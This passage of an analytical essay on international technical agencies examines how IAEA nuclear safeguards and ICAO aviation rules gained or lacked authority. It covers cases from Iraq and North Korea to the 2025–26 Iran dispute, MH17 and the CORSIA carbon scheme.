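Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. It receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, so 520 kg should remain, but the scales show 517 kg. The missing 3 kg may be stuck inside pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it.

The agency uses the *significant quantity* to decide whether such a gap matters. This is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and a weapon typically uses uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. At 60 per cent enrichment, about 42 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Iran's stock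 of 440.9 kg at that level, which is at the centre of the present dispute, contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

Accounting works well at an ordinary power station, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. It is less reliable at plants that handle powders and liquids. A large plant for extracting plutonium might process 8,000 kg a year. If its measurements have a standard error of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors relied on the annual balance alone and accepted a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if about 260 kg were missing, which is just over three times the standard error. The IAEA therefore takes measurements far more often at such plants and keeps inspectors there permanently.

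Measurement, however precise, cannot help with material that a government never declared, because the books contain nothing to compare it with.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the fuel of its research reactors and found the accounts in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb by several methods at once, in other buildings on the same site and at secret plants elsewhere.

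The IAEA discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only because Iraq lost a war. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and let inspectors go wherever they wished. In June Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing a convoy of lorries carrying away enrichment equipment. In September Iraqis held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents it had found describing a weapon design.

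Even diligent inspectors would probably not have found the programme under the 1971 rules, because they had no right to enter the building next door. The Board responded in early 1992 by confirming that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. It also required governments to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it.

### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

The agency acted on its new confidence almost immediately, in North Korea. The country had joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. It told the agency that it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams from damaged fuel.

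Inspectors took samples and found that this could not be true. One isotope in plutonium decays into another element, americium. Chemists remove the americium when they extract the plutonium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the extraction took place. The samples had different ages, which meant North Korea had extracted plutonium several times. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, showed the Board American satellite photographs that pointed to two hidden stores of waste, which could have shown how much plutonium the country had made.

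Blix asked for a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the Board backed him. On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which, with China abstaining, called on it to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, and in 1994 the two governments agreed to freeze its reactor in exchange for fuel oil and new power stations. The freeze broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

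The agency did not need a new treaty to do any of this in 1992. It used a power it had held on paper since 1971, laboratory methods, and intelligence from other governments, which it had been reluctant to accept. The investigation was excellent, but it led a country with a secret programme to shut the inspectors out. The agency has not demanded a special inspection against a government's wishes since.

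### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the Board also wanted inspectors to have a clearer right to search for what a government had not declared. In May 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each country can add to its safeguards agreement. A government that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste stores, including research and the manufacture of equipment, such as centrifuges, that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places well beyond the old strategic points, normally at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, because a few specks of enriched uranium can show what a workshop did years earlier.

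South Korea's case illustrates what the Additional Protocol added. In 2004, soon after bringing the protocol into force, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. The amount was trivial, but the government would have preferred not to disclose it. The IAEA's rules led it to do so anyway, so the agency has some authority in Mitrany's sense.

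The protocol is voluntary, though. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not. Iran signed it in December 2003 and, without ratifying it, applied it until February 2006 and again between 2016 and 2021.

### Did trust or shock make the agency grow?

Mitrany's theory predicts that the agency would gain powers because its members came to rely on its work. The largest expansions of its authority do not fit that account well. Comprehensive safeguards came from a bargain in which the two superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Members created the Additional Protocol because they discovered that Iraq had deceived the agency for years, so they gave it more power after its worst failure.

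Shocks did not always strengthen the agency. In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied without agency inspection. Governments that exported nuclear equipment responded by forming their own body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to set conditions for sales. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the agency later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, but the Council took no action. The shock of 1991 led to new powers for the agency when Washington and Moscow were cooperating and neither wished to protect the Iraqi government.

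The IAEA received these powers partly because its members trusted its competence. In 1991 the Security Council created a new commission to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, but gave the nuclear work to the IAEA because the agency had the people and the laboratories. South Africa had secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the NPT. In 1993 it invited IAEA inspectors to go anywhere and check. Shocks led states to want inspections, and the IAEA was the obvious body to carry them out after more than thirty years of routine work.

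The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich makes an argument closer to Mitrany's in *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), a history of the agency. The IAEA has always promoted nuclear technology as well as policing it, which critics often call a conflict of interest. Roehrlich argues that this double role was essential to the agency's acceptance. Until 1970 it was mainly a scientific and technical body, and its help with training and isotopes gave poorer countries a reason to belong to an organisation whose inspections they disliked. On her account, the services worked as Mitrany expected, at least in keeping members inside. But they did not by themselves give the agency its power to search.

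The political scientist Robert Brown makes the strongest case for the agency's authority in *Nuclear Authority* (2015). He argues that states first turned to the agency because they needed a neutral expert, and that it has acquired real authority over them since the early 1990s. Its members let it judge matters vital to their security and mostly follow its rules. He attributes this partly to the agency's expertise, which governments regard as politically neutral and which produces results they value.

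The 2003 Iraq war is a hard test of this claim. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, and in March 2003 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later, and American investigators afterwards confirmed that Iraq had not revived the programme. Brown's supporters can point out that other governments relied on the agency's findings when they refused to back the war, and that the invaders lost credibility by ignoring them. The agency therefore had some authority, but it did not bind the United States, whose decision mattered most.

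The same thing happened in 2018, when the United States left the 2015 agreement under which Iran had limited its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, even though the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Governments seem to accept the agency's authority over the facts much more often than they accept what those facts imply they should do. Brown is right that even this authority over facts is more than the founders provided for. The agency now has the standing to publicly contradict a great power about uranium in a third country, and most listeners will believe the agency.

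### Whom the inspectors cannot reach

The agency's powers also depend heavily on which country it is inspecting.

| Countries | What inspectors may check |
|---|---|
| About 180 members of the NPT without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful use, and in about 140 of them the wider searches of the Additional Protocol |
| United States, Russia, Britain, France and China | Civil plants that each government offers, from which the agency picks a few |
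| India, Pakistan and Israel, outside the NPT | Only the plants and materials that particular agreements name |
| North Korea | Nothing since it expelled inspectors for the last time in April 2009 |

The five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty can withdraw a plant from their lists of sites open to inspection, and no safeguards agreement gives the agency authority over their warheads. Countries that accepted full inspection have complained about this since 1970. Inspections meant to detect whether a state is acquiring the bomb would tell the agency little about a state that already has it. But the exemption gives the agency more authority over countries that gave up nuclear weapons than over those that did not, which is nearly the opposite of what the Acheson-Lilienthal committee wanted.

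When the Board finds a breach, the consequences depend on the Security Council. The Board has found six countries in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had admitted past activities and cooperated. For the others, the outcome ranged from the dismantling of Iraq's programme, which a war had made possible, to nothing in Syria's case.

### Iran

Iran has now gone through the procedure twice. The Board found it in non-compliance in September 2005 for failing to declare nuclear material and activities, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December and later extended them. *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, notes that the United States added its own wider sanctions, which did much to cut Iran off from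 foreign trade. These pressures helped to bring about the 2015 agreement, which barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent. After the United States left the agreement, Iran exceeded its limits, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing since 2019 to explain traces of uranium at sites it had not declared. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that day, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, and they have still not seen it. The United States also struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began.

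Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an agency report published by an Iranian news site, describes what happened next. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

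The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear sites. The heaviest fighting died down in April. In June Grossi said that a deal between Washington and Tehran gave his inspectors access, but they did not get in. An Iranian deputy foreign minister had said the same week that Iran had no plans to admit them, as The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported.

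On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, and 23 countries voted for it. Russia, China and Niger voted against and eight abstained, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions in the Council, so most observers treated the vote as a gesture. The Board used the same procedure as in 2006, and only the relations among the great powers had changed.

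Grossi sent his next report to the Board on 13 November. Inspectors had made one visit in the previous three months, to the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. They could not say where the 440.9 kg was, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported. The agency aims to check uranium enriched to 60 per cent every month, but had not done so for seventeen months. Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material to other uses.

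In that statement, the agency is not accusing Iran of making a bomb. It believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, and some of the rest may lie under rubble. But the wording has legal weight, because under the standard safeguards agreement the Board may report a country to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no material is missing. The Board does not have to prove that any is. The founders of the system put the burden of proof on the country that holds the material. This protects inspectors against a government that denies them access, but it also works against a government whose records and buildings have been destroyed.

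### The charge of bias

Iran maintains that the agency has taken sides. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes a post in which Iran's mission in Vienna called the agency's reporting "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced". Iranian officials point out that the Board's finding in June 2025 came a day before the first bombs. They accuse Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, and they suspect that inspectors who visited the bombed sites would, in effect, be choosing targets for the next raid. Above all, they object that the agency has not condemned the attacks. In the latest statement of this position, reported in Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on 29 November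 that the agency could not demand to see the damaged facilities until it condemned the strikes.

Grossi replies that he has objected to the attacks and that Iran's duties do not depend on his doing so. He has told the Board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities breaks the UN Charter and the agency's Statute, and that nobody should attack such facilities under any circumstances. But he has stated this as a general rule. In October he told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In his November report he acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and proposed that inspectors return gradually. After the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran complained that this might turn inspectors into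 spies, and Grossi wrote to assure it that they would protect what they learned.

Iran's charge is partly fair. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that the agency was inspecting in June 1981, the Board condemned Israel by name within days. It has not done the same over the Israeli and American raids on Iran. Iran's fear of espionage also has a precedent. In the 1990s, American intelligence used a UN commission in Iraq, separate from the agency, to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Iran has a weaker case against the agency's measurements. The 440.9 kg estimate rests on the work of inspectors who were in Iranian plants almost every day until the strikes, and the agency had been investigating the uranium traces for years before the strikes.

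Iran's charge of politicisation mixes up two parts of the agency that should be judged separately. Inspectors and their laboratories produce the measurements, and the 35 governments on the Board vote on how to respond. Politicisation, the entry of wider disputes into technical work, is clear in the Board, where one of the countries that bombed Iran proposed the resolution against it, but it is much harder to show in the measurements. However, a government facing the consequences of the vote has little reason to care about the difference, and it can retaliate against the Board only by refusing the inspectors.

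Iran and the Western governments are also repeating the argument of 1946 about who should go first. Iran wants an end to the threat of attack before it opens its sites. The Western governments want the sites open now and, at the Board's meeting on 19 November, accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Grossi can offer inspectors at short notice, but he cannot promise Iran that the sites they visit won't be bombed.

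## Why do states follow ICAO's aviation rules?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN specialised agency in Montreal with 193 member states, writes the technical rules for international flying. It cannot fine or ground anyone who breaks them, but most governments follow most of the rules. ICAO gets most of its influence from the fact that an airline cannot fly abroad unless another country lets it land. Some of the governments that met to design ICAO wanted a much stronger body, and two wanted it to own the airliners.

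### The world airline that lost the vote

Fifty-two governments sent delegations to Chicago in November 1944 to plan for civil aviation after the war. The Soviet Union did not attend. Most delegates had spent five years thinking of aircraft as bombers, and the preamble to the treaty they signed on 7 December, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), warns that the abuse of civil aviation "can become a threat to the general security". *Wings for Peace*, a chapter of Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), describes a wide range of internationalist plans to address this threat by putting aviation under an international organisation, which would either regulate it closely or own the aircraft outright.

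New Zealand and Australia proposed that a single airline, owned by all nations and attached to the future United Nations, fly the main routes between countries. Daniel Sullivan, the New Zealand minister who presented the plan, told the conference that competition between private and national interests in aviation "will yet be the cause of another war". Canada wanted airlines to stay separately owned under a strong regulator, which would decide who flew each route, how often and at what fare. Britain leaned the same way. The United States would give an international body real powers only over technical matters.

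The proposal for a world airline lasted about a week. Brazil moved to drop it because it could not win unanimous support, and only its two sponsors voted against the motion, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Aviation Control* (1944). Adolf Berle, who led the American delegation, praised the idea but said no body yet existed "to which we could commit so much of the fate of all nations".

National interests influenced all of these positions. *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944), an editorial in New Zealand's Southland Times, conceded that the ownership plan came from countries "relatively weak in air power", which had the most to gain from it. Zaidi finds the same mixture of internationalism and national interest in Britain and the United States. During the war, American factories had built transport planes while British ones concentrated on fighters and bombers, so an open market in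 1945 would have been largely American. Many British internationalists wanted a powerful authority partly to hold American airlines back. Most American internationalists agreed with their airlines that flying needed very little regulation.

The regulator failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on the *fifth freedom*, an airline's right to pick up passengers in one foreign country and carry them to another. The American Historical Association gives the example of a flight from New York to Calcutta. Without the fifth freedom, the airline could not refill the seats of passengers who got off along the way, and long routes lost money unless governments subsidised them. Roosevelt appealed to Churchill personally and hinted that Congress might become less generous with wartime aid, but Churchill told his delegation to finish only the technical arrangements.

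The technical work went very well. ICAO's *Proceedings of the International Civil Aviation Conference* lists ten subcommittees on subjects such as airworthiness, pilots' licences, maps and accident investigation, and within weeks they had drafted rules on most of them. *Aviation Plans*, a wire report from that November, quotes the New York Times correspondent, who called the outcome an American victory because the new body would only advise and consult outside the technical field. Governments exchanged routes through bilateral agreements, beginning with an Anglo-American one in 1946, and for decades they let the airlines fix most international fares among themselves.

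Mitrany had named aviation as a task to organise universally, and he expected an agency's powers to follow from its task. Safety, routes and fares were all parts of the same business, but the delegates at Chicago limited ICAO's powers to what Washington and London could agree on.

### How a rule is made

ICAO calls its rules Standards and Recommended Practices, or SARPs. A standard binds a member state unless that state gives notice that it will do something different, and a recommended practice is advice. The nineteen annexes to the Chicago Convention now contain more than 12,000 SARPs, on subjects from runway lights to the carriage of lithium batteries.

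The rule on pilots' English shows how governments make ICAO's rules. In November 1996 a Saudi airliner and a Kazakh one collided near Delhi, killing all 349 people on board. The Kazakh crew had descended below the height the controller gave them, and investigators thought their poor English was partly to blame. In 1998 the ICAO Assembly, where every member state has a vote, asked for stronger language requirements. The Air Navigation Commission took on the work. Governments nominate its nineteen specialists, and the Council, ICAO's governing body, appoints them. Experts working for the commission drew up a scale of six levels of English, and member states commented on the draft.

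ICAO's Council adopted the language proficiency standard in March 2003. Adoption requires a two-thirds vote. A standard then takes effect unless more than half of member governments object within a few months. Because silence counts as consent, ICAO does not need the unanimous ratification that crippled the American confederation. Pilots and controllers on international routes had to reach the fourth level of proficiency by March 2008. Many countries were not ready, so the Assembly gave them three more years if they published plans for meeting the standard.

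David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, the lawyers who wrote the chapter on ICAO in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), attribute much of the agency's success to a division of labour. Governments choose the aims and approve the result, while experts work out the details in a setting that is less political but "never entirely apolitical".

A standard usually has no force over a pilot until a national authority writes it into domestic law. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments first, and for a standard on engine emissions the Environmental Protection Agency had to make a separate rule. This process can take years. A passenger also usually cannot sue over an ICAO standard in the way that the Dutch importer Van Gend en Loos could sue over the Rome treaty.

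Under Article 38 of the Convention, a state that finds it "impracticable to comply in all respects" with a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. When the Council amends a standard, members have sixty days to give notice. The United States has filed many differences. For example, it gives altimeter settings in inches of mercury, while most of the world uses hectopascals, and foreign crews have to know this before they descend towards New York. A difference that everyone knows about is fairly safe, but it is more worrying when a government neither follows a standard nor reports that it doesn't, which ICAO has complained about for decades.

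ICAO members cannot opt out of the rules of the air over the high seas. The Council can adopt these rules by a two-thirds vote, and they bind even the governments that voted against them, which makes ICAO supranational over a large part of the planet. Governments accepted this easily because the high seas are no state's territory.

### What a licence is worth abroad

When a Kenyan captain flies to Paris, Article 33 of the Convention requires France to accept the licence Kenya gave her and the certificate Kenya issued for her aircraft, as long as Kenya's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. If every country checked every foreign crew and aircraft for itself, international flying on anything like its present scale would be impossible.

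Article 33 also gives each government a reason to keep to the standards. If Kenya's requirements fell below the minimum, France could stop accepting Kenyan certificates and Kenyan airlines could lose their routes. Heffernan and Schwartz observe that this risk usually puts pressure on a state that has filed a difference to meet the standard again. Each country depends on the others to check properly instead of checking for itself, which is close to the reliance Mitrany described.

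Until the 1990s, hardly anyone checked whether states followed ICAO's rules. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people, and in 1992 the FAA began to assess the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines flew to the United States. Many governments disliked having an American agency judge them. ICAO offered voluntary assessments, and then in January 1999 began regular audits of all its members. Its founders had not given it the power to do this. The Assembly passed a resolution, and governments signed agreements to let the auditors in, without amending the Convention.

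The auditors examine governments and leave airlines and airports to them. They ask whether a country has an aviation law, enough qualified inspectors, a proper procedure for licensing airlines, and a record of acting when it finds something wrong. The result is a score for *effective implementation*:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply to the country × 100

A country with 600 satisfactory answers to 800 questions scores 75 per cent. The world average has been close to 70 per cent in recent years, and countries' scores range from below 20 to nearly 100. At first ICAO gave the full report only to the country concerned. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that ICAO should publish the results, which are now on its website.

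An average score of 70 per cent seems low given ICAO's reputation for high compliance. The score measures how well a government supervises aviation, which may differ from how safely its airlines fly. A small country, for example, may have few inspectors but one well-run airline. Some scores are also years old, because ICAO cannot revisit every country often. But the gap is real, and it suggests that countries comply best with the rules that other countries can check, such as those on an aircraft's equipment and its crew's papers when it lands abroad.

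### Thailand's red flag

Early in 2015, ICAO's auditors found that Thailand's aviation department had too few qualified inspectors and had licensed airlines without checking them thoroughly. Thailand did not fix this in the time allowed, and in June ICAO put a red flag beside its name on the public website to mark what it calls a *significant safety concern*.

ICAO did nothing more, but other governments imposed penalties. Japan and South Korea had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In December the FAA moved Thailand from Category 1, for countries that meet ICAO's standards, to Category 2, for those that do not. Thailand depends heavily on tourists, and its military government replaced the department with a new authority, hired foreign experts, and made the airlines apply again for their licences. Several that missed the deadline had to stop flying abroad. ICAO removed the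 red flag in October 2017, but the FAA was not obliged to agree and kept Thailand in Category 2 until April 2025.

The FAA can also act without an adverse audit from ICAO. In May 2021 it put Mexico in Category 2 after its own assessment. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican planes under their own flight codes. Mexico returned to Category 1 in September 2023, after the FAA helped its aviation authority improve. The European Union publishes a list of airlines banned from flying there, sometimes including every airline from a country.

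So the force behind ICAO's rules comes largely from the two richest aviation markets. A government whose airlines fly to neither has less to fear, though African airlines have long complained that the European list damages their reputation even on routes outside Europe. The United States is harder to discipline. When two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, ICAO had no power to ground the model. China grounded it within a day of the second crash, in March 2019, and most of the world followed before the FAA did. Other authorities had stopped relying on American certification, so the United States had to ground the plane too.

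The Convention contains penalties. The Council can judge disputes between members, and if it finds that an airline is disobeying a final ruling, Article 87 requires every member to close its airspace to that airline. Article 88 requires the Assembly to suspend the voting rights of a government in default. But the Council first decided a dispute on its merits in 2025. Until then, governments mostly settled their disputes or used the arbitration clauses in their own air agreements.

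### Taiwan and Qatar

Taiwan controls some of the busier airspace in East Asia, with well over a million flights a year before the pandemic, but has no seat at ICAO. ICAO's Council recognised the government in Beijing as China's representative in 1971. In 2013, when relations across the strait were good, Taiwanese officials attended the Assembly as guests, under the name Chinese Taipei. In 2016 Taiwan elected a president whom Beijing distrusted, and ICAO has not invited it since. When China opened a northbound air route near the middle of the strait in 2018 without Taiwan's agreement, Taiwan could not raise the matter at ICAO.

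Taiwan is not a member of ICAO and has to obtain its standards second-hand, but it still follows them, and the FAA rates it Category 1. Its airlines need to land in Los Angeles and Tokyo whether or not ICAO will deal with Taiwan. This is strong evidence that market access matters more for compliance than membership does. Taiwan's exclusion also counts against the claim that ICAO's task determines its shape, since there is no technical reason to leave Taiwan's airspace out of the discussion.

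Qatar was a member and had a different problem. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft as part of a wider boycott. Qatar controlled almost no airspace, because Bahrain managed most of the traffic around it. Within about two months ICAO helped arrange extra routes over international waters so Qatar's planes could get out safely.

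Qatar also asked the Council to rule that the closure was illegal. The four governments replied that the real dispute was about terrorism and interference in their affairs, which an aviation body had no authority to judge. The Council disagreed, and in July 2020 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, upheld its decision. The Council never ruled on whether the closure was legal. ICAO had handled the technical side of the dispute within weeks, but it had very little to do with the political settlement that ended the boycott in January 2021. ICAO's members later agreed to let Qatar manage an air region of its own.

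### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where pro-Russian separatists were fighting Ukrainian forces. All 298 people on board were killed. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia to the ICAO Council. The American Society of International Law notes that they relied on Article 3 *bis* of the Convention, which forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Governments added that article after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Russia stopped taking part in the case in 2024.

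On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had failed to meet its obligations. ICAO (2025) described this as the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. The formal decision followed on 30 June, and the Council told Russia to negotiate with the two governments over reparations. Russia appealed to the ICJ in September, claiming that the Convention "does not apply to situations of armed conflict" (The Moscow Times, *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling*, 2025). The judges will have to take this argument seriously because the Convention leaves governments their freedom of action in war, but it fits poorly with Russia's insistence in 2014 that it was not a party to the fighting.

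Russia filed its full written case on 29 June 2026. TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman's complaint that the Council's members are not independent judges but "merely representatives of ICAO member states". The complaint is fair, since Council members are officials who answer to their governments, and they voted on evidence that came largely from a Dutch-led investigation. But Russia gave up the chance to contest that evidence before the Council, and it can now do so before judges at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Iran has also appealed to the ICJ, over a case that Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain brought after Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020 (ICJ, *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom*, 2025).

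The ruling has changed little for the victims' families. Five governments were still asking for "full cooperation" in September, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026). Article 87 does not help, because it bars airlines that disobey the Council, and the party at fault here is a state.

Russian airlines lost most Western routes in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Sanctions also ended the leases on several hundred foreign-owned airliners in Russia. Russia kept the planes and registered them there while many were still registered in other countries, which the Chicago Convention forbids. ICAO raised a red flag that June, but Russia kept flying them, mostly on domestic routes. Thailand had changed its aviation law and its regulator to get its routes back, but obeying ICAO would not have restored Russia's routes,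 because Russia had lost them for reasons unrelated to its safety inspectors.

Russia also lost its Council seat in the October 2022 election. When it stood again in September 2025, it won 87 of the 93 votes it needed, as Ryan reports in *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*. Russia's transport ministry said the result damaged ICAO's authority. In November 2026, members elected Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia to four new seats, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*. Russia did not stand, according to the Ukrainian foreign minister's account in UNN's *Russia did not even dare to run for the ICAO Council*.

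By Mitrany's reasoning, Russia probably belongs on the Council, since it is the world's largest country and many of the shortest routes between Europe and Asia cross it. The vote that left it off was partly a punishment for the war, but it also had a basis in aviation, because the Council had raised concerns about interference with the satellite signals pilots use to navigate. Russia denies causing the interference.

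### Carbon offsets

Aircraft emissions are the best test of whether ICAO's authority can widen, because the subject is close to its existing work and governments gave it the job. The Kyoto climate protocol of 1997 told rich countries to pursue limits on emissions from international aviation through ICAO. Fifteen years later ICAO had set no limit, so from 2012 the European Union required all airlines, including foreign ones, to hold emissions permits for flights into and out of Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to do the same. The Union then suspended the requirement for long-haul flights to give ICAO more time.

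ICAO's members agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) in 2016. Airlines pay for projects elsewhere, such as protecting forests, to make up for the sector's emissions above a baseline, which is now 85 per cent of the 2019 level. The scheme does not cap emissions. If airlines emitted 600 million tonnes in 2019 and 612 million in a later year, the baseline would be 510 million and they would have to offset the other 102 million, a sixth of that year's emissions.

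Participation in CORSIA is voluntary until the end of 2026, and about 130 countries have joined. It becomes compulsory in 2027 for all but the poorest countries and those with little air traffic. Heffernan and Schwartz report that China and Russia refused to join the voluntary phase, arguing that its targets penalised developing countries, but said they would join the compulsory one. The European Union has threatened to apply its own scheme again if CORSIA falls behind. The title of Gibertini's *Unanimous Support for CORSIA at ICAO General Assembly* (2025) suggests that governments are content with the scheme, though it is easy to support because it has so far cost airlines little.

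CORSIA, ICAO's carbon-offsetting scheme, lacks the accepted means of enforcement that makes the safety rules work. Other governments accept Germany's right to turn away a badly maintained airliner because it would endanger people in Frankfurt, but an airliner whose owner has bought no offsets poses no such danger. Only the European Union tried to make carbon a condition of landing, and the United States and China together forced it to retreat. ICAO extended its work to carbon emissions mainly because Europe had threatened to act without it.

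### A deep agency in one field

ICAO meets the earlier test of Mitrany's mechanism better than the IAEA does. It has done its job for some eighty years, it holds an auditing power its founders withheld, and governments such as Thailand's have reorganised themselves after it found fault with them. Mitrany was right that it is easier to give an agency another job than to amend its constitution. ICAO gained its auditing power through an Assembly resolution, whereas an amendment enlarging its Council from 36 seats to 40, agreed in October 2016, needed ratification by two-thirds of the members and came into force only in June 2026, according to ICAO's *Assembly 43rd Session (Extraordinary)* (2026).

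ICAO has also taken on some work beyond flying. It specified the format of the two lines of machine-readable characters in modern passports because airport queues were a problem for airlines, and most countries now use the same format at land borders. Its Assembly created a task force on artificial intelligence in 2025, though Gibertini makes clear that the task force covers AI in aviation.

None of this has brought ICAO closer to the powers governments refused it in 1944. It does not license routes or set fares. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States imposed its own passenger screening rules, and it may turn away airlines that do not meet them. Heffernan and Schwartz expect governments to keep acting alone or in regional groups in these areas. Eight decades of daily cooperation on radio frequencies and runway markings have made international flying very safe, but governments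 are not noticeably more willing to share control over who may fly where.

The most thorough exception is in Europe, where the European Community opened its members' aviation markets to one another's airlines between 1993 and 1997. By the end, an Irish airline could fly between two Italian cities without Italy's permission. Governments did this through shared laws that national courts could enforce. ICAO had been setting standards for all of those countries since the 1940s, but it had no legislature or court through which to open their markets.

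## Do technical agencies earn trust by doing their work well?

Thailand rebuilt its aviation authority because its airlines were losing routes, so it had reason to satisfy ICAO's auditors whether or not anyone in Bangkok thought they had a right to judge Thailand. Mitrany thought people would also come to accept an agency because it served them well. Such acceptance should survive a decision that goes against them. If it does not survive, an agency keeps its authority only while each government finds it worthwhile to obey.

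### By the people or for the people

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf treats Abraham Lincoln's "by the people" and "for the people" as two separate reasons to obey a government. Under *input legitimacy*, a law binds us because we, or people we chose, made it. A government has *output legitimacy* when it solves problems that people cannot solve alone, as long as safeguards stop officials from using their power for themselves. If the engineers of a river commission stop the spring floods, they have output legitimacy even though nobody elected them.

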